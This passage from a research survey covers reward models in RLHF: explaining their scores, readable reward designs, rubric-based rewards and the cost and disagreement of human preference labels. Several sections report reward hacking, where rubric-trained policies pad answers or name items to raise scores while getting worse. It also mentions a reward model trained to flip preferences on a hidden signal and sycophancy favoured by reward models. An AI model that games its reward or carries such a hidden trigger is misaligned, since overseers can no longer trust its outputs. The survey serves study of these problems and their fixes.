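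| Repair | Flipped pairs restored | Original pairs still ranked correctly | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Suppressing the suspect features | 29.5% | 85.8% | 81.4% |
| Learned correction | 20.5% | 93.8% | 87.1% |

Neither repair restored a third of the flipped pairs, so the features that reveal a flip are mostly not enough to explain it. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording, since GPT-4o rewrote all the flipped pairs and none of the originals. The pairs came from a deliberate search for wordings that cause a flip, so they show that harmless rewording can reverse a preference, but not how often it does.

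The results were better for simpler causes. When the researchers flipped preferences by adding a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one, the learned correction restored 81.3% of the pairs. In another reward model, deliberately trained to reverse its preferences on a hidden signal, suppressing the suspect features restored 95.1%. The causal claim is well supported in these two cases. Paraphrases seem to spread their effect over too many features for a short list to capture.

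Researchers usually discover a feature in a language model by observing when it is active, and then use it to intervene. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) argues that a feature more strongly associated with a behaviour does not necessarily have a larger effect on that behaviour when switched off.

### Turning scores into a rubric

Most people would rather read an explanation in words than a list of features. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO, a method from OpenAI that searches for a rubric that reproduces a reward model's preferences. An LLM judge reads the rubric and two responses, and estimates the probability that the first is better. The search looks for

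$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first response a 73% chance of being preferred. The divergence is about 0.04 if the judge's estimate is 60%, and 0.46 if it is 27%. The objective therefore penalises confident disagreements much more than small ones.

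A language model writes the rubrics, and the researchers train it by reinforcement learning in a loop of four steps:

1. The model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs, and the rubric's score is its agreement with the reward model.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
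4. The researchers' system reviews the attempts and rewrites the model's instructions to reflect what worked.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models for chat. One was trained on data from Population A, people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other on data from Population B, experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. A top-scoring rubric for Population A ranked relevance and usable content above accuracy and described concrete content such as code or lists as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also listed a preference for a confident tone and for accepting the user's premise instead of questioning it, and a possible penalty for refusing to guess.

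The rubric for Population B favoured responses that did exactly what the user requested, with few extras, and refusals of fewer than 60 words. It penalised invented details, menus of options and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. The researchers see mild sycophancy in the first reward model and more factual discipline in the second. But the two populations had also seen different prompts and responses, so the contrast reflects differences in both their tastes and the material they judged.

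In a separate test, ARGO examined a reward model that compares the appearance of web pages. The rubrics gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred an attractive page with broken buttons.

### What a quarter of the pairs can hide

For Population A, rubrics fitted to the reward model's scores were about 76% accurate on held-out pairs, while rubrics fitted to the users' own choices were about 64% accurate. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out the noise in individual choices, which gives the search a cleaner target. They don't specify which labels they used to calculate each figure. If they tested each rubric against the kind of label it was fitted to, the comparison would mainly show that the reward model is more predictable than the users, not that the rubrics fitted to its scores describe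 the users better.

If the 76% measures agreement with the reward model, the judge picks the other response in about one pair in four, compared with one in two for random guessing. A capable judge would beat random guessing even without a rubric, because it and the reward model both tend to favour clear and correct answers, so the criteria explain only part of the agreement.

Some of the remaining disagreements must be near-ties, where the reward model favors one response at 51% and the judge favors the other at 51%. Others may arise because one rubric covers everything from sales reports to legal documents, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. But some could reflect preferences that no criterion mentions. A policy in training gains reward for anything that raises the score, whether or not the rubric mentions it. A developer can therefore use a rubric like this to spot a bias, but the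 reward model may still have biases that the rubric doesn't show.

Agreement also can't show that a particular criterion drives the scores. *RewardExplainer* tests explanations one at a time. A language model compares a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one and proposes specific behaviours that might explain the gap. The method then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. The researchers use DPO to train the language model to propose behaviours that pass both tests.

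Across three reward models, GPT-4o's proposed explanations passed both tests 35 to 38% of the time, and those from the explainer trained on feedback from the tests passed 38 to 48% of the time. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting of the responses rather than wrong explanations. The trained explainer's explanations scored 82 to 92% on a separate measure of how well they predicted the reward model's preferences. A developer who checked only the predictions would have trusted many explanations that the altered responses did not support.

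### Explaining the data instead of the network

Another option is to explain the comparisons a reward model learns from. Constitutional AI is a training method in which written principles guide the feedback that a language model gives. In *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) describes *Inverse Constitutional AI*, the reverse problem of finding principles that account for existing feedback. He began with synthetic data, for which researchers can know the correct principles in advance. He also used the method to detect unexpected biases in preference data and to compare the preferences of individual users and demographic groups. A related toolkit, Feedback Forensics, measures which personality traits the feedback encourages.

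Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use sparse autoencoders to search preference data for concepts that are significantly more common in preferred or rejected responses. Their method flagged a weakening of safeguards in Dolci, a widely used public dataset, and a policy trained on the data became easier to trick into harmful answers. To test whether they could block a concept once they knew about it, they planted traits such as overconfidence and forced cheerfulness in 5% of the training prompts. Trained policies picked up the traits, but targeted interventions, such as subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, greatly reduced them in most cases.

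A developer can use these methods to spot problems before training begins, but they describe only the data a reward model could learn from. Two reward models trained on identical comparisons can still rank freedom and love differently, and no summary of the comparisons would show that difference.

A third possibility is to explain one score by pointing to the training examples behind it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, represent a response by its activations just before the final layer, $\phi(x,y)$. They represent each training comparison by the difference between the activations of its chosen and rejected responses. Their algorithm then adds the nearest comparisons one by one until some weighted average of them reproduces the response's activations:

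$$\phi(x,y)=\sum_i \omega_i\big(\phi(x_i,y_{c,i})-\phi(x_i,y_{r,i})\big),\qquad \omega_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\omega_i=1.$$

The final layer is a weighted sum, so the same weights reproduce the score, apart from any constant. If the algorithm finds three comparisons with reward gaps of 4, 2 and 1, and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the response's reward is $2.0+0.6+0.2=2.8$. If no weighted average fits exactly, the method explains the closest point that such an average can reach.

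The arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't show that those three comparisons caused the score. They are close to the response in the finished network, but training on quite different examples might have put the response there. The method also explains the score itself, although comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt.

To test the explanations, Liu and colleagues took responses that a trained policy had got wrong, found the comparisons that supposedly led to them, and partly reversed the reward model's training on those comparisons. They then trained the policy further on the revised reward, and GPT-4 preferred its new responses to the old ones 73 to 81% of the time. The gain is large, but their main experiments don't include a version that reverses training on randomly chosen comparisons, so extra training on the prompts that had gone badly might have helped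 whichever comparisons they picked.

### Is a reward model easier to study than a policy?

Some of these researchers dispute that reward models are especially opaque. Christian and colleagues call them the most direct encoding of human values in AI systems. A policy's behaviour combines the reward with the base policy's tendencies, the KL penalty and training to refuse certain requests, whereas a reward model scores any text directly. When the researchers looked instead at trained policies' most probable one-word answers, they found mostly common words such as "The" and "A". They consider the loss of a separate, inspectable reward model a disadvantage of DPO.

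Nadaf gives structural reasons for the same view. A reward model has one output to explain, while a language model produces probabilities for 50,000 or more possible next tokens. The direction $w$ is fixed, so researchers don't have to decide what to measure against. The training data already contains the pairs of better and worse responses that patching requires.

These are good reasons to think that a reward model is easier to test, though they don't show that its scores are easier to explain. A complete list of one-word answers revealed that some group names score badly, without anyone having to guess this first. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers, so complete lists are practical only for very short answers. Nadaf also suspects that having a single output makes the causes of a score harder to trace, since many routes through the network can lead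 to the same number.

The argument also depends on access to the network's weights, which a researcher needs to calculate contributions or patch activations. Nadaf notes that the reward models inside leading companies' training systems are closed to such tools. For the two chat reward models that OpenAI examined with ARGO, outsiders have excerpts from the rubrics.

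## Reward models designed to be readable

Explaining a trained reward model is slow and the results are uncertain, so some researchers design reward models whose scores split into named parts. This helps only if each part measures what its name suggests and the scores stay accurate.

### Named scores with visible weights

The simplest design scores a response separately for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then adds up the scores using weights that a developer can see. ArmoRM, one of the two reward models that Nadaf traced layer by layer, works this way. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it from an ordinary Llama-based reward model with 8 billion parameters. They froze that network, replaced its single output with 19, and fitted the new outputs to ratings from eight datasets. Ratings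 contain information that comparisons discard, since a pair of responses rated 5 and 1 and a pair rated 3 and 2 both become "the first is better".

A small second network reads the prompt and sets the weights, so that safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a mathematics problem. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, which is itself one of the 19, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others. The reward is

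$$R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big),$$

where the weights $g_i$ add up to 1 and each $\lambda_i$ makes the adjusted score uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset.

Suppose a user asks for advice, and the weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for correctness. Let $\lambda$ be 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.25 for correctness.

| | Concise answer | Padded answer |
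|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6 | 9 |
| Correctness | 9 | 7 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 8 |
| Adjusted helpfulness | 5 | 5 |
| Adjusted correctness | 8.5 | 5 |
| Reward | 6.05 | 5.00 |

The concise answer wins by 1.05 points, all from correctness. Without the adjustment, the padded answer would have won 8.4 to 6.9. A developer who dislikes the result can see which number to change.

But a developer can't tell what in an answer produced each score. They can see that an answer got 9 for helpfulness, but not whether the 9 came from useful detail or a flattering phrase. All 19 scores are weighted sums of the same internal values, so for any one prompt the total is also a single weighted sum of those values, as in the original reward model.

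The design didn't reduce accuracy. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The gain may come from the detailed ratings rather than the design. RewardBench tests only the total score, not whether each individual score measures the quality it is named after.

### Scorers that specialise

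ArmoRM needs ratings for every quality it scores. A *mixture-of-experts* reward model can instead learn several scorers, called experts, from ordinary comparisons. A router sets each expert's weight based on the prompt. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training leaves the experts hard to tell apart because the router weights them almost evenly.

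They added three terms to the training loss. The first pushes the router to give most of the weight to a few experts for each prompt, the second pushes it to use all the experts about equally across prompts, and the third penalises experts whose scores rise and fall together. They tested the result on questions about four broad topics: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. For each expert, they took the 50 questions on which it received the most weight and calculated what share belonged to its main topic. This share, called *purity*, rose from 60.8% to 84.8%. On a question about whether to crack garlic ten minutes before cooking it, the cooking expert received 88% of the weight.

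| Reward model | Accuracy, four topics | Accuracy, larger mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Single scorer | 70.7% | 83.5% |
| Ordinary mixture | 72.9% | 84.8% |
| Specialised mixture | 70.2% | 83.8% |

Specialising lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on the first dataset and 1.0 on the second, which left the mixture about as accurate as a single scorer. Two reward models built from sparse autoencoder features did much worse on the larger dataset, at 75.7% and 60.4%.

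High purity means that an expert handles a recognisable kind of prompt, but it doesn't show which qualities the expert scores highly in an answer. The cooking expert would have the same label whether it gave higher scores for accuracy, length or a friendly tone.

Changing the router's weights is a stronger test. In another dataset, the preferred answer depended on which of 40 qualities, such as clarity or creativity, the user wanted. Giving full weight to the expert most associated with a quality corrected more than 60% of the pairs that the mixture got wrong without that expert. Randomly chosen experts also changed many verdicts, so only part of the effect comes from matching the expert to the quality.

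The specialised experts were also easier to recombine. Adjusting only the router on 50 examples of a new preference raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the ordinary mixture. A policy trained on a reward adapted to favour creativity beat one trained on the unadapted reward by 53.0% to 45.5%. This shows that the adaptation carries over to a policy, but the experiment didn't compare readable rewards with ordinary ones.

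### Factors and features

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, calculate the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k,\qquad \theta_k\ge 0,\;\Phi_k\ge 0,$$

where $\theta_k$ is how strongly factor $k$ is present in a response and $\Phi_k$ is the factor's weight for all responses. Training pushes most of these values towards zero. No factor can subtract from the total, so a developer can read the reward as a short list of credits.

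With 40,000 comparisons, this design raised a small reward model's RewardBench score from 64.5 to 72.5. The researchers also tested it on pairs in which the worse response is longer and better formatted. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12, but accuracy rose only from about 34% to 36%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Weakening the link with length didn't remove whatever was misleading the reward model on these pairs.

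The training doesn't name the factors, so GPT-5 labeled the most heavily weighted ones after reading responses that activated them. Its labels include unsafe compliance and meaningless output. Since factors can only add to the reward, either the reward model raises the reward for bad responses or these labels don't describe what the factors detect. Similar groups of factors appeared when the researchers repeated the training, so the factors are fairly stable, but this doesn't show that their labels are correct.

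A policy trained on this reward with PPO beat the original policy in 50% of GPT-4.1's comparisons and lost in 22%. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs preferred it by 51% to 31%. Neither result shows that this reward is better than an ordinary one, because the original policy had not been trained on an ordinary reward. In a best-of-N test that compared the two kinds of reward model, the ordinary one led to overoptimisation, while the factor model stayed in line with a gold model.

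Another approach is to add features whose meaning is known in advance. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave ten text models four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt, and whether it refuses the request. On Anthropic's comparisons, the best model's accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. Toxicity alone raised it to 78%, similarity to 77%, length to 75% and refusal to 74%. They did not train a policy.

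This reward model gives each feature a visible weight, but it also includes a term that multiplies the features by the network's internal values. The effect of length on the score can therefore vary from one response to the next for reasons nobody can read. Setting the visible weight on length to zero would not remove a length bias, because the network still receives the whole text. Higher accuracy here means predicting annotators' choices better, including any they made because an answer was longer.

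### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric-based reward replaces the learned score with written criteria, which an LLM judge applies to each response. ARGO's rubrics approximate an existing reward model, whereas here the rubric itself defines the reward. In a widely used version by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model reads a reference answer to each prompt and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that prompt. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers set the weights at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion ($c_j=1$) or not ($c_j=0$), and the reward is

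$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion with a weight of 1.0, one important criterion with a weight of 0.7 and one optional criterion with a weight of 0.3. A response that meets only the last two earns $(0.7+0.3)/2.0=0.5$, and the developer can see that the response missed the essential criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. Policies trained this way did better overall, although the single rating hides how much each criterion counted. They tested policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

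| What the judge saw when rating responses in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by a language model worked as well as those written by people, provided the model had a reference answer. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, so it may favour policies trained on rubrics. None of these policies was trained on a preference model that gives each response a single number.

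Judging a small training run can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes one that cost about $12 in judge fees and used about 320 prompts, each with around seven expert-checked criteria. The average training score rose until the third pass through the data, then declined.

The weights can also be fitted to data instead of set by hand. *From Constitutions to Control* used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 criteria, then selected 89 of them and fitted their weights to a language model's rankings of responses. When Google's Gemma 3 supplied the rankings, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see the error and reverse it before training, which they could not have done as directly with a reward model that outputs only a single number.

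The judge cannot score some criteria from the response alone. For example, agreement with a user may be sincere, so the judge scores sycophancy by comparing the response with new ones written after the user's opinion is removed from the prompt.

### Policies trained on rubrics and on single scores

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) directly compares a checklist reward with other rewards. The researchers sampled pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, used each reward to pick the better response in a pair, and trained the policy on the results with DPO. For the checklist reward, a larger Qwen model wrote yes-or-no requirements for each prompt after seeing responses of varying quality. It then scored each response 25 times on each requirement, and the researchers averaged the scores. Short programs helped check exact requirements,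 such as whether a given word appears.

| Reward used to pick the better response | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork, a single-number reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| The same LLM judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Comparing the last two rows gives the clearest evidence for checklists, because the same model was the judge in both. Skywork's reward model ranked fourth on RewardBench at the time, but training on it made the policy worse on IFEval. A reward model's accuracy in ranking responses is therefore a poor guide to how training on it will change a particular skill.

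However, IFEval and InFoBench test whether responses meet explicit requirements, which is what a checklist rewards. On AlpacaEval, which tests general requests, the policy trained with Skywork won by a large margin. The experiment supports using checklists for detailed instructions more than it supports the broad claim in the title.

A second comparison, in *From Constitutions to Control*, concerns biased labels. The researchers trained policies to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men, and changed a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical choice. Policies trained with ordinary reward models increasingly followed the stereotype in both job and film recommendations, while those trained with rubric rewards hardly changed.

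The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently by gender, but none that records which gender benefits, so the fitted weights can barely represent the stereotype. The same restriction would keep the reward from learning a good preference that no criterion covers. These policies learned by imitating the highest-scoring response from a fixed set. The researchers say reinforcement learning, which optimises harder, might still exploit the rubric.

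### Meeting the criteria with worse answers

Other experiments confirm that concern. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases and noise, so a policy can raise its score by appealing to the biases alone. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separated such mistakes by the judge from faults in the rubric.

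To measure the judge's mistakes, they trained a policy on medical questions and regularly checked which criteria the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these new credits that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges mistakenly gave full credit when a response met half of a two-part criterion, credited claims the response only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

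Training with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't fix the rubric's flaws. The three stronger models preferred the trained policy to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. LLM judges err more often by favouring long answers than short ones, so bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the original policy's shorter answers.

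Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly reward responses for what they include. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that a response meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Their evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and they trained only one policy in each setting.

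*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that after rubric training, a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The paper traces much of the damage to adding up the scores for individual criteria.

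The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the original policy's answers and scoring them again. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Shortening the trained policy's answers by 42% didn't restore their quality, so length alone wasn't the problem.

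Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if a response meets all of them. If a response meets each criterion $i$ independently with probability $p_i$, the expected credit for a group of weight $w$ is $w\prod_i p_i$. For example, a group might contain two easy criteria, each met 90% of the time, and a hard one, the right decision about urgent care, met 10% of the time. A small increase in the probability of meeting the hard criterion raises the expected credit by $0.9\times0.9\,w=0.81w$ times that increase, compared with $0.9\times0.1\,w=0.09w$ times for the same increase on an easy one. In a simple sum with equal weights, both improvements would add the same credit.

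Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. Together, these changes raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained policy's 54.1. They also raised the score on the detailed criteria to 35.0. A language model applied both sets of criteria, so clinicians might judge the answers differently.

The damage wasn't universal, since two judges that saw no rubric both preferred the rubric-trained policy in writing and dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the original policy in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so neither result is very trustworthy.

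Other repairs change how training uses the criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trains on one group of criteria at a time, which beat fixed weighted sums on HealthBench for policies with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces hand-set weights with learned ones, and the resulting policies wrote answers 11 to 48% shorter than policies trained with a plain sum. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random, which makes any one set harder to exploit. None of these methods can penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover, so *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training begins.

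## Studies of human labels and what they cost

The last complaint about learned rewards is that they need too much human labour. Whether that is fair depends on what annotators have to do, what their time costs, and how many must judge the same answers before a developer can trust the result.

### What annotators do

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured how well candidates recognised sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. Those who passed worked from written instructions and asked questions in a shared chat room. When they ranked responses to train the reward model, they put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluations, however, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because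 the researchers cared more about those.

Labeling instructions can also have side effects. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, and the researchers suspect this was partly because they had told the contractors to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty.

The contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine responses and so contained 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Ranking nine responses takes much less reading than judging 36 separate pairs, which would mean reading 72 responses. But the 36 comparisons in a ranking aren't independent. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most $\log_2 362{,}880\approx18.5$ bits of information, about half of what 36 separate choices could carry. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward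 model overfitted after one pass through the data, because each response could appear in up to eight pairs. Processing all the pairs from one ranking together prevented this overfitting.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding task at Nvidia. Annotators rate each of two responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and explain each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words. Then they say how strongly they prefer one response and justify that preference in 10 to 50 words. They may use a search engine but not a language model. A typical conversation and its two responses total about 6,000 characters, so for each comparison an annotator reads roughly a thousand words and writes at least 110.

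Under the guidelines, annotators should also skip some prompts, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice. A reward model trained on these labels therefore gets no direct evidence about which of two medical answers is better.

### How many labels people supply

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. People checked a small part, language models and reward models checked the rest, and the team kept 26 million pairs.

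| Source | What people labelled | What models labelled or checked |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts, by about 40 contractors | Nothing |
| Lightman and colleagues (the PRM800K dataset) | About 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions | Nothing |
| Wang and colleagues | 40,476 pairs, three to five judgements each, by more than 6,400 annotators | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues | Fewer than 500,000 pairs, by fewer than 20 annotators | Most of 26 million pairs |

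Even 500,000 may greatly overstate the human work behind the Skywork data. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

More preference pairs did not help unless somebody had checked them. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier public one, which had 70 billion parameters.

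### Prices, pay and working conditions

Academic researchers often publish what they paid for labels. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to fill in a survey, talk with chatbots and rate the responses, which took 70 minutes on average. That is about £15,750 in wages for 68,371 rated responses, or 23 pence each. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports the same hourly rate for the quicker job of deciding whether TikTok comments were hateful. The researchers paid $416 to have 5,000 comments labelled, or 8.3 cents each, and a quarter of the money went to the recruitment platform.

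Comparisons of long answers cost more. Liu and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, for work that took between ten seconds and five minutes. Some of their annotators were unpaid co-authors. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $1.30 per comparison, based on an earlier project that spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers for about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. At that price, 10,000 comparisons cost $13,000, which a university can afford.

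Pay also depends on where the annotator lives. In *CuBEs* (2026), a study of chatbot behaviour in 12 cultures, the crowdsourcing platform's standard rates were $13 an hour in the United States, $7 in Nigeria, $6 in the Philippines and $5 in India.

Companies tend to disclose less. Ouyang and colleagues say they had most comparisons labelled only once "for cost reasons", but not what each label cost. They do say that collecting the data and training on it cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. The final reinforcement learning run for the largest model used less than 2% of GPT-3's training computation.

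Nvidia's paper includes accounts from its two labelling vendors of how they treat annotators. Scale AI says that pay is fair and competitive and varies with skill and local living costs, and that contractors can report concerns anonymously. Translated, which handled the languages other than English, says that its active annotators earn at least the local minimum wage, and that it limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for work. The paper gives no figures for pay or hours, so outsiders cannot check these accounts.

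Labeling can also expose annotators to unpleasant content. OpenAI's contractors had to read responses and mark whether they contained sexual or violent material or encouraged self-harm. Nvidia removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses before annotators saw them.

### What a majority vote can fix

Any price per label assumes that one label is enough. Suppose one of two answers is better and each annotator independently identifies it 70% of the time. The chance that a majority of $n$ annotators is right, for odd $n$, is

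$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{\,n-k}.$$

| Annotators | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% |
| 15 | 95.0% |

Reaching 90% takes nine judgements per pair. At $1.30 per judgement, labelling 10,000 pairs this way would cost $117,000, compared with $13,000 for one judgement per pair. A reward model can pool single labels from many similar pairs, so a developer with a fixed budget may do better to label more pairs than to collect more judgements on each. Extra judgements are easier to justify for a test set, where every label is treated as the correct answer.

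InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair has a better answer and each annotator finds it with probability $a$, two annotators agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, so 72.6% agreement implies that $a$ is about 0.84. A reward model that always picked the better answer would then match a single annotator's choice about 84% of the time. But the same agreement rate would arise if annotators were unanimous on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, and then no reward model could match more than about 73% of their choices. The reward models matched 72.4%, which is 11 points below the limit in the first case and almost at the limit in the second. Most pairs had only one label, so there was no way to tell which case applied.

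Whether more votes help depends on why people disagree. They correct careless mistakes if the mistakes are independent, but they don't help when neither answer is better. Liu and colleagues found many pairs in which a user had asked something vague and both responses asked for clarification in slightly different words, so even with fifteen votes the winner would be decided by chance.

Annotators can also disagree because their values differ. If 55% of people want a secular reply to a question about grief and 45% want a religious one, a large enough vote will almost always favour the secular reply, and the label won't show how close the vote was. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that training on such labels rewards a model as much for a decisive choice when annotators were divided as when they mostly agreed. The earlier result about Borda count describes what a reward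 model does when it receives all of the divided votes.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt, that some answers reflect no preference at all. An annotator who has to pick one of two responses will do so even without preferring either. The paper argues that researchers should establish whether people have stable preferences before working out how to combine them. One simple check would be to show the same annotator the same pair a week later.

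How to treat a dissenting vote also depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement, annotators who supply evidence, and annotators who have authority to decide. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, a dissenter has misread the instructions. If they supply evidence about some fact, adding more annotators will help. If they have authority to decide, discarding the minority's votes is a political choice and needs to be defended as one.

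Developers often remove disagreement from their data. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements of each pair that were closest together and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Agreement in the finished dataset was 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but this is a poor guide to how much the annotators originally disagreed because it was measured after the filtering. Liu and colleagues prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs, and they acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences.

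### Who the annotators are

OpenAI's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. For Nvidia's general questions, 57% of annotators were in the United States and 17% in Britain. For its programming questions, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. Volunteers can be less varied than paid workers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one crowdsourced dataset whose annotators were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26.

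Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models depend on which contractors label the training data. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for the groups they were trained on and 69.6% for the fifth. The small drop suggests that the models' accuracy didn't depend on the preferences of a few individuals. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test can't show what people outside that pool would have chosen.

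PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries and talked with 21 language models, often about divisive subjects, with no guidelines on what makes a good answer. The ranking of the models depended on who was asked. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. With a sample of only 100 participants, chance alone could change the order of the top ten models.

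Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When they drew the 100 only from American men, Americans in general were less satisfied than when they drew a representative sample. When they drew only white Americans, average satisfaction was slightly higher, but people who weren't white were worse off, so an average can hide a loss to a minority. No model suited most people. Even the American participants' favourite was the top choice only 45% of the time when they saw it alongside up to three others.

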